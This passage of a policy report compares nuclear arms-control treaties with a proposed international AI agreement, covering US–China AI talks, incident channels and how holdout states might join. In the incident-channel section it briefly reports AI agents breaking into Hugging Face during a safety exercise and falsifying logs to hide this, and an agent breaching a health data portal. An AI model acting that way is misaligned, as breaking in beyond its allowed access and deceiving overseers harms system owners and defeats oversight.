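The Outer Space Treaty forbids its parties to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on the Moon or anywhere else in space. In 1967 no state was known to have such weapons there, and missiles on land and in submarines could already deliver nuclear warheads. The treaty does not restrict those missiles, even though many of them pass through space on the way to their targets.

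Joining also exposed a state to very little scrutiny. The International Trade Centre, a UN agency, notes in its guide to treaties that this one provides for consultation but not enforcement. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to put in orbit. Russia denied it, and the treaty gave nobody a right to inspect the satellites.

Even the Outer Space Treaty took 42 years to reach all nine nuclear-armed states. Of those nine, only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had ratified it when it took effect in October 1967. North Korea joined in March 2009, a month before it launched a rocket that it said was carrying a satellite, so it probably wanted the launch to look lawful.

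All nine have also joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925. It banned the use of chemical and biological weapons but not their possession, as AMPEID's *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)* explains. North Korea was the last of the nine to join, in 1989, according to North Korea in the World's *War, Arms Control, and International Crime*. The nine have therefore all accepted rules on where they may put weapons and how they may use them, but neither treaty limits how many weapons a state may have or how powerful they may be.

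Like the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, a ban on superintelligence would forbid something before any state had it. But some governments hope AI will make them richer and let them dominate the world, which governments in 1967 did not expect from orbiting warheads.

### France, China and the Partial Test Ban

Nuclear tests in the 1950s spread radioactive fallout across the world, and public alarm grew after an American test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban in 1958. Verification was a major obstacle, according to PNND, an international network of legislators. The Americans and British wanted inspectors to check whether a suspicious tremor was an earthquake or an underground explosion, but the Soviets thought the inspectors would be spies.

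In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom gave up on a complete ban on nuclear tests and instead prohibited those in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. Underground tests remained legal, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*. The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August, and it took effect on 10 October.

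France had first tested a bomb in 1960 but had not yet built a hydrogen bomb. President Charles de Gaulle wanted a deterrent that did not depend on the United States, and he turned down President Kennedy's offer to discuss nuclear assistance if France signed. China had not yet tested a bomb, and its government denounced the treaty as a fraud meant to preserve the existing nuclear powers' monopoly. China exploded its first bomb 14 months after the signing. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

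The rule was the same for every state but burdened some much more than others. The United States and the Soviet Union had already carried out hundreds of tests and could continue underground, while France and China still needed to learn what the others knew. The treaty nevertheless greatly reduced fallout, because the two states responsible for most of it had joined.

Records conflict on whether China joined later. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty banning nuclear weapon tests in the atmosphere* lists a Chinese accession in February 1991. The UK government's *UK Depositary Status List* has no Chinese entry, but it covers only documents deposited in London. The UK Parliament's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* lists the Republic of China (Taiwan) for the version kept in Washington. Beijing had stopped testing in the atmosphere by 1991, so joining then would have changed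 little.

The three governments based their limit on what they could verify rather than on where the danger began. An AI treaty that banned only the largest training runs would make a similar compromise. Inspectors could check compliance without searching every building, but smaller projects could continue out of sight, as underground tests did.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's two classes of member

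The NPT allows states that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 to keep their arsenals, while all other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the nuclear-armed members promise to help others use nuclear technology peacefully and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

France and China had both tested nuclear weapons before the treaty's cut-off, so they could have joined in 1968 without giving up any warheads, but they waited 24 years. Hansard (1992), the record of debates in the British Parliament, dates China's accession to 9 March 1992 and France's to 3 August. Both kept testing until 1996. A government may therefore refuse even a generous offer for decades if it dislikes the countries making it or sees no harm in waiting.

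India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India called it discriminatory because India would have had to renounce nuclear weapons permanently while its neighbour China kept them. Pakistan would not sign unless India did. Israel would have had to open all its nuclear sites to inspectors and give up weapons it does not acknowledge having.

Formal membership in the Non-Proliferation Treaty did little to reveal what North Korea was building. North Korea joined in 1985 but took more than six years to sign the inspection agreement that the treaty required within 18 months. In February 1992 the British government called this a breach, according to Hansard. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, suspended the decision, and left in 2003, three years before its first nuclear test.

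Some people, including the writer Sebastian Mallaby, want an AI equivalent of the NPT, so it matters how well the treaty worked. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* replies that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the NPT, and that American promises to defend allies did more than the treaty to stop others. That count includes Israel, which probably had its first weapons before the treaty took effect, and leaves out South Africa, which dismantled its bombs and joined the treaty in 1991. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but far fewer did. Nobody can say how much of this was due to the treaty and how much to American protection, but the two worked together, because an ally that felt safe had less to lose by signing.

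Ukraine is the most discouraging example for a state considering giving something up. It agreed to send the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia and joined the NPT in December 1994, in return for written assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea 20 years later. Any government asked to limit its AI in exchange for a promise of security will know this history.

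### How one rule kept the full test ban out of force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, including those underground. It cannot take effect until all 44 states it names have ratified it. These states helped negotiate the treaty and had nuclear reactors at the time, so the list included every country thought capable of building a bomb.

According to the CTBTO (2026), which runs the treaty's monitoring network, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it by July 2026. Nine of the 44 required ratifications were still missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine states as the United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea, Egypt and Iran. The first seven have nuclear weapons.

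The negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty did not want it to take effect without the states most likely to test, so they required 44 named states to ratify it first, which gave each of them a veto. If each had been 95% likely to ratify, independently of the others, the chance of all 44 ratifying would have been only about 10%. In practice, each refusal also gave other states a reason to refuse. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and China has not ratified it either. When Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, Putin said he was matching the American position.

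Disputes unrelated to nuclear testing also hindered the treaty. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* reproduces objections by Iran and Lebanon to putting Israel in the treaty's regional group for the Middle East and South Asia. They said this would make it very hard to form the governing council. Iran also complained that the treaty banned explosions but left other ways of improving weapons "wide open". Critics of a cap on training compute could similarly object that it would still let developers improve AI through better algorithms.

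The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention chose a less demanding rule, under which the treaty would take effect 180 days after any 65 states had ratified it. Hungary became the 65th in October 1996, when only three of the nine nuclear-armed states (Britain, France and India) had ratified. The United States and China both ratified on 25 April 1997, four days before the treaty took effect, and Pakistan and Russia followed by early November. States that ratified late risked losing influence over how the inspectors would work, and their chemical companies faced trade restrictions. An AI treaty could not copy this rule exactly, because it could then take effect without binding any state that has advanced AI. It could instead require ratification by the United States, China and a certain number of other states.

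The test ban has had some effect without being in force. Since 1998 only North Korea is known to have carried out a nuclear test, and the monitoring network registered all six of its explosions, according to AP. But inspectors cannot visit a suspected test site until the treaty takes effect. The United States accuses China of a secret explosion in June 2020 with a force of about ten tons of TNT, which China denies. The CTBTO detected no such explosion, though experts say its network can miss very small ones. Inspectors might have helped settle the dispute, but neither the United States nor China has ratified the treaty.

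### A ban on biological weapons without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids members to develop, produce or keep biological weapons and requires them to destroy any they have. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on the prohibition of the development, production and stockpiling* lists all nine nuclear-armed states except Israel as parties. President Nixon had renounced these weapons in 1969, partly because the United States did not need them to deter anyone.

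The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents, secretly expanded its biological weapons programme around the time it joined. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

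Negotiators then spent six years drafting a system of inspections. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would fail to catch cheats but might learn secrets from American biodefence laboratories and drug companies. Governments and AI companies could raise both objections to data center inspections.

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention routinely visit declared sites and can also carry out challenge inspections, according to IDSA's *About Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*. Inspections made the convention easier to trust but did not guarantee compliance. In 2017 inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stocks, and in 2018 Britain accused Russia of poisoning a former spy in Salisbury with a nerve agent it had never declared.

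China's statements about the Chemical Weapons Convention are a useful guide to how it might negotiate over AI. When it signed in 1993, it warned against abusing inspections and demanded an end to all export controls inconsistent with the convention, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*. When it ratified in 1997, it repeated the warning but asked only that the convention promote trade. It also urged the countries with the largest stocks to ratify, but did not wait for Russia, which had the largest. China may therefore settle for less than it first demands on AI inspections and chip controls, though it declared no usable chemical stocks and so had less to give up under the convention.

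### Who must join after New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Its inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023 over Western support for Ukraine but promised to respect the limits. He later offered to keep respecting them for a year beyond the treaty's expiry on 5 February 2026. Trump did not accept and asked for a new agreement that included China.

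*US says new nuclear deal should include China* (Larson and Tandon, 2026) describes the positions diplomats set out at the UN's disarmament conference in Geneva the day after the treaty expired. The stockpiles in the table are SIPRI's estimates.

| State | Military stockpile | Position in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 | China must accept limits too |
| Russia | 4,400 | Talks should include Britain and France |
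| China | 620 | The largest arsenals must shrink first |
| France | 290 | All nuclear-armed states should reduce the risk of nuclear use |
| United Kingdom | 225 | Talks should concentrate on the United States, Russia and China |

Each position has some military logic. American planners worry about having to deter Russia and China at the same time, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. China can answer that this would still be little more than a quarter of the present American stockpile. According to TRT World, China's ambassador told the conference that it was not "fair, reasonable or realistic" to expect China to join three-way talks. Russia and the United States deploy about the same number of warheads, but counting those of Britain and France would add 400 to the American side.

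Each obvious compromise would upset somebody. An equal limit of 1,550 deployed warheads would let China, with 34, expand its deployed force to about 45 times its present size. A freeze at present numbers would leave China permanently far behind. The positions are also convenient, because each government can blame another for the lack of an agreement. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are not yet part of the argument, and including them would add more rivalries.

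### The talks of October and November 2026

Officials from the five nuclear-armed members of the NPT met in New York in the week of 5 October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). The five states have held these consultations, known as the P5 process, since 2010, though not often and never with their leaders present. France, the current chair, had asked the others to discuss ways to reduce risks, a halt to producing material for warheads, the test ban and a future security framework. None of the five has publicly described the outcome.

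The United States and China have also talked quietly about China's arsenal and the alleged test. CNN reported that they had discussed visits to each other's nuclear sites, but Chinese officials denied having proposed any. On 8 October, an American official repeated the accusation against China at a public event at the UN and argued that the test ban's verification system was inadequate. Several diplomats called the presentation confrontational.

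Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Apart from their general declaration, they agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but set out no steps toward limits. Xi's statement did not repeat China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before it joins arms control, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out, and this omission may have been the most promising sign.

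That omission may mean little. Trump told Fox News the same morning that the Chinese would stop building if the United States cut 2,000 weapons, which he called hard to do. If he described their position accurately, Beijing still wants the United States to cut its arsenal but has specified by how much. That cut would leave the United States with about 1,700 warheads, nearly three times China's present total.

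In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Kimball is unimpressed by the new dialogue, noting that the P5 process has produced no tangible arms control results in more than 15 years. He wants all five states to freeze the size of their nuclear forces while they negotiate. A freeze would stop the buildup quickly, but China would have to accept, at least for a time, the inferiority it has always refused.

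### What carries over to AI

A weaker state resists a limit that would keep it weaker, and whether an AI limit would do that depends on its details. A common ceiling on training would let China catch up, while a freeze on chip stocks would preserve the American lead in hardware. China would probably prefer the common ceiling for the same reason that it could accept an equal limit on warheads but not a freeze.

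The MIRI draft could recreate the NPT's two classes of states, though less obviously. Because it leaves existing models in use, the United States and China would keep models that India could never lawfully match with one of its own. The NPT similarly let states that had tested by a certain date keep their weapons, an arrangement India has refused since 1968. Giving every member access to the existing models might reduce India's objection, but it would not give India the independence it wants.

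Governments would also insist that certain other countries join. The Trump administration already justifies its refusal to slow down by pointing to China. Russia could argue that Google DeepMind's work in Britain should count as American, while India would insist on China's participation and Pakistan on India's. For now, such demands are less of an obstacle than in nuclear talks because frontier AI is concentrated in two countries. Russia has some grounds for demanding that nuclear limits count British and French warheads, but neither country has a comparable position in AI.

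Talks on AI could also collapse over disputes unrelated to AI. China met the United States for nuclear talks once, in November 2023, then broke them off because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The United States ended its strategic dialogue with Russia after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Warheads are easier to count than AI models. A state needs rare materials and a large industry to make a warhead, and satellites can photograph the silos, bombers and submarines that carry it. Anyone with the files for an AI model can copy it in minutes. New START went almost six years without inspections, and for most of that time both sides seemed to stay roughly within its limits. An AI limit probably could not hold through such a gap, because a small hidden site could exceed the MIRI draft's limit within weeks.

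A limit on warheads also stays effective for longer. New START's limit of 1,550 warheads restricted Russia in 2025 about as much as in 2011. A cap on training compute would weaken as algorithms improved, so negotiators would have to revise it far more often than any nuclear limit.

Civilian use is an even larger difference, since many hospitals and banks already depend on AI and none depend on nuclear warheads. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent than any nuclear treaty, because it lets inspectors into private factories and leaves useful chemicals on the market. But its negotiators could list the chemicals that mattered most for weapons. That is harder with AI, because a model that helps one person repair software may help another attack it.

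The Washington Free Beacon therefore argues that no sane leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools while attacks continue. This is a strong objection to a treaty that would take away existing tools, but a weaker one to a limit on future models. Such a limit would let defenders keep the tools they have and stop attackers from getting stronger ones, if everyone complied.

Governments may have a reason to limit AI that was mostly missing from nuclear arms control, because a state could lose control of its own AI, while its nuclear arsenal seldom threatens the state itself. The closest nuclear parallel is fallout, which contaminated the testing states' own people, and the United States and the Soviet Union did stop testing in the air. But they could still test underground, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had just brought them close to nuclear war. Neither fallout nor the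 crisis persuaded France or China to sign the test ban.

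## Choosing the order in which states join

Negotiators who want all nine nuclear-armed states in one AI agreement could start with the United States and China, with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, with all nine, or with every member of the UN. States that help write a treaty can shape it to suit themselves, while those that join later must accept or reject a text that others wrote. France and China rejected the Partial Test Ban Treaty in this position.

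### Four places to start

Starting with the United States and China requires the fewest signatures, and those two have most of the computing power that a limit would restrict. They could also settle the hardest question, whether the United States will give up its lead, without seven other governments asking for concessions at once. But excluded states such as Britain and France may resent a treaty written in Washington and Beijing. The Korea Times reported that European leaders were indignant at not being invited when Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, likened the meeting to Yalta, where three leaders helped shape postwar Europe in 1945.

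The P5 have a legal power that no other group has. If none of them vetoes and at least nine of the Security Council's fifteen members vote in favour, the council can impose obligations on every UN member. It did so in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires all states to have laws against terrorists and other private groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. That resolution bound India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea without their signatures. A similar one could require every state to stop companies on its territory from training AI above a limit. But North Korea has defied several council resolutions on its own weapons, so a legal duty would not guarantee compliance.

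Talks among all nine nuclear-armed states would give each a say before the text was settled, but the invitations would cause trouble. Israel could hardly attend a meeting of nuclear-armed states without admitting that it is one, and several governments would object to giving North Korea that status. Organisers could avoid this problem by using the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, because all nine already belong to it along with dozens of other states. But the conference decides by consensus, and since 2009 Pakistan has used that rule to block negotiations on a ban on producing material for warheads, which it fears would lock in India's larger stocks.

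A process open to all UN members would suit Russia and China, whose diplomats say AI rules should be made at the UN. It would also bring in the Netherlands, South Korea and other suppliers of chips and chipmaking machines. No state has a veto in the General Assembly, so a majority could approve a treaty that the nine nuclear-armed states disliked. This happened in 2017, when 122 states at a UN conference adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The treaty took effect in 2021, and none of the nine has joined it.

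| Starting group | Who could block it | Early sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Either government, or the US Senate | The two keep meeting but neither proposes a limit, or both sign and no other nuclear-armed state follows within a year or two |
| P5 | Any of the five | The five repeat shared principles and put off writing a draft |
| All nine | Any of the nine, if they decide by consensus | Disputes over attendance and the agenda use up the first year |
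| Every UN member | Nobody can veto the text, but any state can stay out | Many states sign, but none with frontier AI |

Starting with two states rather than all nine makes some agreement more likely, but doesn't by itself make full membership more likely. If each state has an independent 90% chance of consenting, as in the earlier example, and the order changes nobody's mind, the chance that all nine eventually join is 39% either way. If the example of the first two raised each of the other seven to 95%, that chance would be 57%. If resentment lowered each of them to 80%, it would be 17%. The case for starting with two therefore depends on whether their agreement would attract the others or put them off.

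### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Afterwards, the United States said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and China said it had objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology. The two governments issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round under President Biden.

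After Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, both governments recorded that the leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement covers only one use of AI and includes no way to verify compliance. It may also have been easy to agree to, since neither government had announced any plan to let a machine make that decision.

Cooperation then stalled until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry said that he and Xi had agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "protocol" intended partly to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. The two states can agree on that aim more easily than on a limit on governments, because neither has to give up anything of its own.

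The first session took place during trade talks in New York and Washington between 20 and 23 September. China's commerce ministry describes the dialogue as part of the two countries' trade consultations, in an account reproduced in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Bessent leads the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side. After Xi's state visit later that week, both governments announced that they would meet again by the end of November and create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), matches the American one on both points.

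Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the White House's statement that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but China's announcements kept the ordinary term. This small discrepancy shows that each government may describe the same agreement differently within days. Berkowitz also noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel, or what one side would have to tell the other.

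Bessent set out a slightly larger agenda on 10 November. He expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想* points out that he did not commit to restricting development. Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips again.

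Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent told CNBC they had reached an understanding that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first wording would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might cover only the order to begin an attack.

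No written statement specifies which version the leaders meant. Xinhua reported only that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

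Russia is not part of any of these arrangements. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the full text of the three-power declaration issued the same day, does not mention AI.

### Whether the November session took place

It is not publicly known whether the second session of the US–China AI dialogue took place. A short item in Taiwan's United Daily News, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, says the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November and their teams had held several rounds of preparation on the agenda and participants. On 24 November, Abiri's Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as due that month. No report of the meeting or any result is known from the eight days after the planned date.

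The US and Chinese governments may have met quietly, or they may have postponed the session, possibly because of trade tensions. On 25 November, two days before the planned meeting, the United States announced new tariffs, including 20% on China, and China said it reserved the right to respond. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

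Putting the AI dialogue under the trade negotiators helps because Bessent and He already meet often and have direct access to their presidents, but a quarrel over tariffs could then interrupt the AI talks. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Announcing a definition of "incident" there, or even a date for the next session, would be better evidence that the dialogue is working than another statement about human control.

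### Why analysts call these steps confidence-building measures

An article in War on the Rocks (2026), a defence and foreign policy website, classes the September arrangements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals easier to understand and so reduce the risk of an accidental war. It says they are not arms control because they would not restrain AI development or change the balance of power between the two countries, and they have no verification or enforcement.

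That risk justifies the effort. According to the article, Washington and Beijing came close to war in spring 2026, during American operations against Iran, because of a false intelligence report that an AI system had produced. A working channel might let one government ask the other about such a report before acting on it.

The incident channel still needs much preparation. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need a common threshold for telling each other, and probably technical staff to run the system. Triolo suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Recently, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a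 safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

Others would set the threshold higher. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has more reason to report an accident, because doing so may stop the other side from mistaking it for an attack.

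### Whether such steps lead to limits

Supporters of small steps hope that these steps will build enough trust for larger ones. Several Cold War confidence-building measures did come shortly before or alongside treaties that limited weapons, but the dates of the negotiations suggest that something other than trust built by those measures explains the timing.

| Confidence-building measure | Limit that came with it or later | When talks on the limit began |
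|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet hotline, June 1963 | Partial Test Ban, August 1963 | 1958 |
| US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, May 1972 | Limits on missiles and missile defences, signed a day later | 1969 |
| European rules on announcing military exercises, 1975 | Limits on tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe, 1990 | 1973, in an earlier forum that failed |
| US-Soviet Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, September 1987 | Ban on intermediate-range missiles, December 1987 | 1981 |
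| India-Pakistan agreement not to attack nuclear sites, 1988 | None | No such talks |
| US-China agreement on military safety at sea, 1998 | None | No such talks |

In the four cases that ended with a limit, governments began discussing limits before agreeing on the confidence-building measure. In the other two, they held no such talks. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of nuclear sites every January since 1992, and both have kept enlarging their arsenals. Six cases are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that confidence-building measures help governments that already want a limit and do little to make other governments want one.

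An AI incident channel could later carry declarations about chips and training runs. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers carried the notifications that the missile treaty required, so its negotiators did not have to invent a new system. Agreed methods of testing models would also help, because a limit on dangerous abilities needs a test that both sides accept. Neither would solve the problem of finding hidden data centers.

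Even a good communication channel works only while both sides want to use it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An article in War on the Rocks cites Russia, which announced that year that it would stop sharing military information under a European agreement. The article also warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself.

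Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, formerly of the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the present relationship allows. China is near enough to the American frontier to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept the present order. If McGuire is right, more such sessions would not bring a limit closer until something else changed, such as a serious accident or a new government. Abiri proposes discussing what developers must do before they release a system, a subject somewhere between incident reports and limits. A shared rule on this would at least oblige companies in both countries to delay some models.

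### Rival forums for everyone else

Other states can discuss AI in several forums, whose membership follows existing rivalries. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, in July 2025. Russia is one of its founders, and Western states have stayed away. China presents the organisation as a way to share AI with developing countries. A limit that began there would have Chinese and possibly Russian support, but it would not include the United States, which has the most computing power.

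The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to all nine nuclear-armed states, but it has no authority to negotiate limits on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, along with a scientific panel of 40 experts, and scheduled annual meetings, the first in Geneva in July 2026 and the second in New York in 2027. The resolution that created them restricts both bodies to non-military AI, and the meetings end with a summary by the chairs instead of a negotiated text. In February 2026, the United States voted against appointing the panel's members. The Dialogue could still help smaller states understand a treaty and might make them readier to join one.

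Western governments mostly cooperate among themselves. The G7 countries wrote a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. The following year, the United States, Britain, France, the EU and six other members formed a network of government institutes that test AI. Neither group includes China or Russia. These groups have more technical expertise than the UN Dialogue, but China has an obvious reason to distrust any standard they produce.

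The summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023 now seem less likely to bring rival states together than they once did. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China, France and India signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain declined. Even the Bletchley declaration was supported by only six of the nine nuclear-armed states, fewer than a limit would need.

A state can use the split between forums to appear willing to talk while avoiding commitments. Russia can say that it will discuss AI only at the UN, where it knows the United States opposes global control, and the United States can offer talks in groups that exclude Russia. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would make this harder, because each could bring the same text to the forum it leads. Until then, another forum probably wouldn't bring in more states.

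### How the other seven would come in

The MIRI draft follows the first route and predicts that the agreement will come about in stages as political will grows. The United States and China would lead a coalition, place their own chips under monitoring and accept the same limits. Other states would then have reason to join, because members could use the coalition's monitored computing for permitted work, while outsiders would face growing diplomatic and economic pressure.

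The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows that a treaty can start with some states and add others later. In 1987, 24 states and the European Community signed it. It could take effect once 11 parties representing two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals had ratified it, so the largest users had to take part but no single small state could delay it. The protocol restricted trade with states that had not joined. China and India stayed out at first because they thought the rules would hold back their industries. In 1990 the parties created a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. All nine nuclear-armed states are now members.

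Two of the protocol's inducements would be hard to copy. It gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but letting states train larger models for another ten years would defeat the purpose of an AI limit. Companies also found substitutes for the banned chemicals, but no permitted product replaces the military lead that a government hopes to gain from AI. Money might help persuade India to accept a limit on commercial AI, but it would do less to persuade a government whose main concern was its deterrent.

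How early the seven states are needed depends on the limit, because only a low limit, such as MIRI's, would restrict Britain, France, India and Israel from the start. None of the seven has stated terms for joining, so the entries below are judgements based on each state's position and capabilities.

| State | When the agreement would first need it | Most plausible way in |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Before the United States and China sign, because it can sabotage projects and veto sanctions | A share in writing the text, a seat on the governing council and assurances about its nuclear forces |
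| United Kingdom | At the start under a low limit | Alongside the United States, which already supplies much of its AI |
| France | At the start under a low limit | A national signature covering military AI, with EU approval for commercial AI |
| India | At the start under a low limit | Equal rules for China, access to existing models and a seat on the council |
| Israel | At the start under a low limit | American assurances and protection for sensitive sites |
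| Pakistan | Once it could train large models, or earlier if India insisted | At the same time as India |
| North Korea | Early for a promise not to sell chips or stolen models, later for restraint in training | Through China, in return for economic help |

Russia is the hardest state to fit into a sequence that begins with the United States and China. It has too little computing power to earn a place in the first negotiation but enough weapons to endanger the result. Washington and Beijing could consult Moscow privately while drafting the text, which would give it some influence but no veto. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that at Shenzhen Xi proposed regular exchanges and a crisis-communication mechanism among the three powers. They could use such a mechanism to warn one another about AI incidents before anyone discussed limits. European governments would dislike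 this three-way arrangement, so Britain and France would need their own parallel consultations.

If India waited for China to ratify the agreement and Pakistan waited for India, Pakistan would join last of the three. Negotiators could instead let India and Pakistan sign early, on the condition that their obligations begin on the same day. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a modest precedent, since the United States and China ratified it on the same day.

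Britain, France and India may also doubt that the United States and China would ever give them seats on the Executive Council, though the MIRI draft allows seats to be added later. The two countries could reserve seats in the original text and fill them as states ratified. A larger council would be slower to lower the compute limit as algorithms improved, but fewer states might agree to be governed by a council of two.

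## Dealing with states that refuse, cheat or leave

A state that never signs an AI agreement is not bound by it, one that signs and then cheats violates it, and one that gives proper notice can leave lawfully. In each case, other governments may want to stop a dangerous project, and if the state has nuclear weapons, they have to do so without starting a nuclear war.

### Inducements and pressure for a state that refuses

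The MIRI Technical Governance Team would first make membership worth having. Besides sharing the coalition's computing, richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring, which costs a small country more relative to its economy. In a talk on the draft, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher describes nuclear power as the compensation that the NPT gave to states without nuclear weapons. The coalition would be safer offering AI services than chips because it can cut off a service if a state breaks the rules, though Russia and India will like the offer less for that reason.

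India could put its commercial data centers under monitoring in exchange for chips, without signing the AI treaty. It accepted a similar bargain in 2008, when the United States and other suppliers agreed to sell it civilian nuclear technology although it had never joined the NPT. In return, India separated its civilian reactors from its military ones and opened the civilian ones to inspectors. Under an AI deal, its military computers would remain unmonitored, so the coalition would need some limit on their size.

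Security guarantees and sanctions relief depend on promises that a later government can break. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 and gained sanctions relief in January 2016, but the United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003, and in 2011 NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korean officials have cited Libya as a reason to keep their nuclear weapons.

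If inducements fail, the MIRI team would have members refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to any state that still refuses to join, ban imports of its AI services and discourage researchers with sensitive knowledge from travelling there. Trade sanctions and visa bans could follow. Western governments have already cut Russia and North Korea off from advanced chips, so any new pressure on those two would have to come mostly from China.

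The offers and threats below are judgements about what might matter to each state. None of the five governments has named a price.

| State | What members could offer | What members could threaten | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Relief from sanctions, monitored access to modern chips, assurances about its nuclear forces | Loss of Chinese chips, models and trade | It has put up with heavy sanctions rather than change its policy on Ukraine |
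| Israel | A firmer American security guarantee, continued supplies of chips | Cuts in American military aid and chip exports | It hid its weapons work from American visitors to its Dimona reactor in the 1960s |
| India | Access to the best existing models, a seat on the council | Loss of chips, and of foreign customers for its AI services | The United States lifted most of its 1998 sanctions within about three years |
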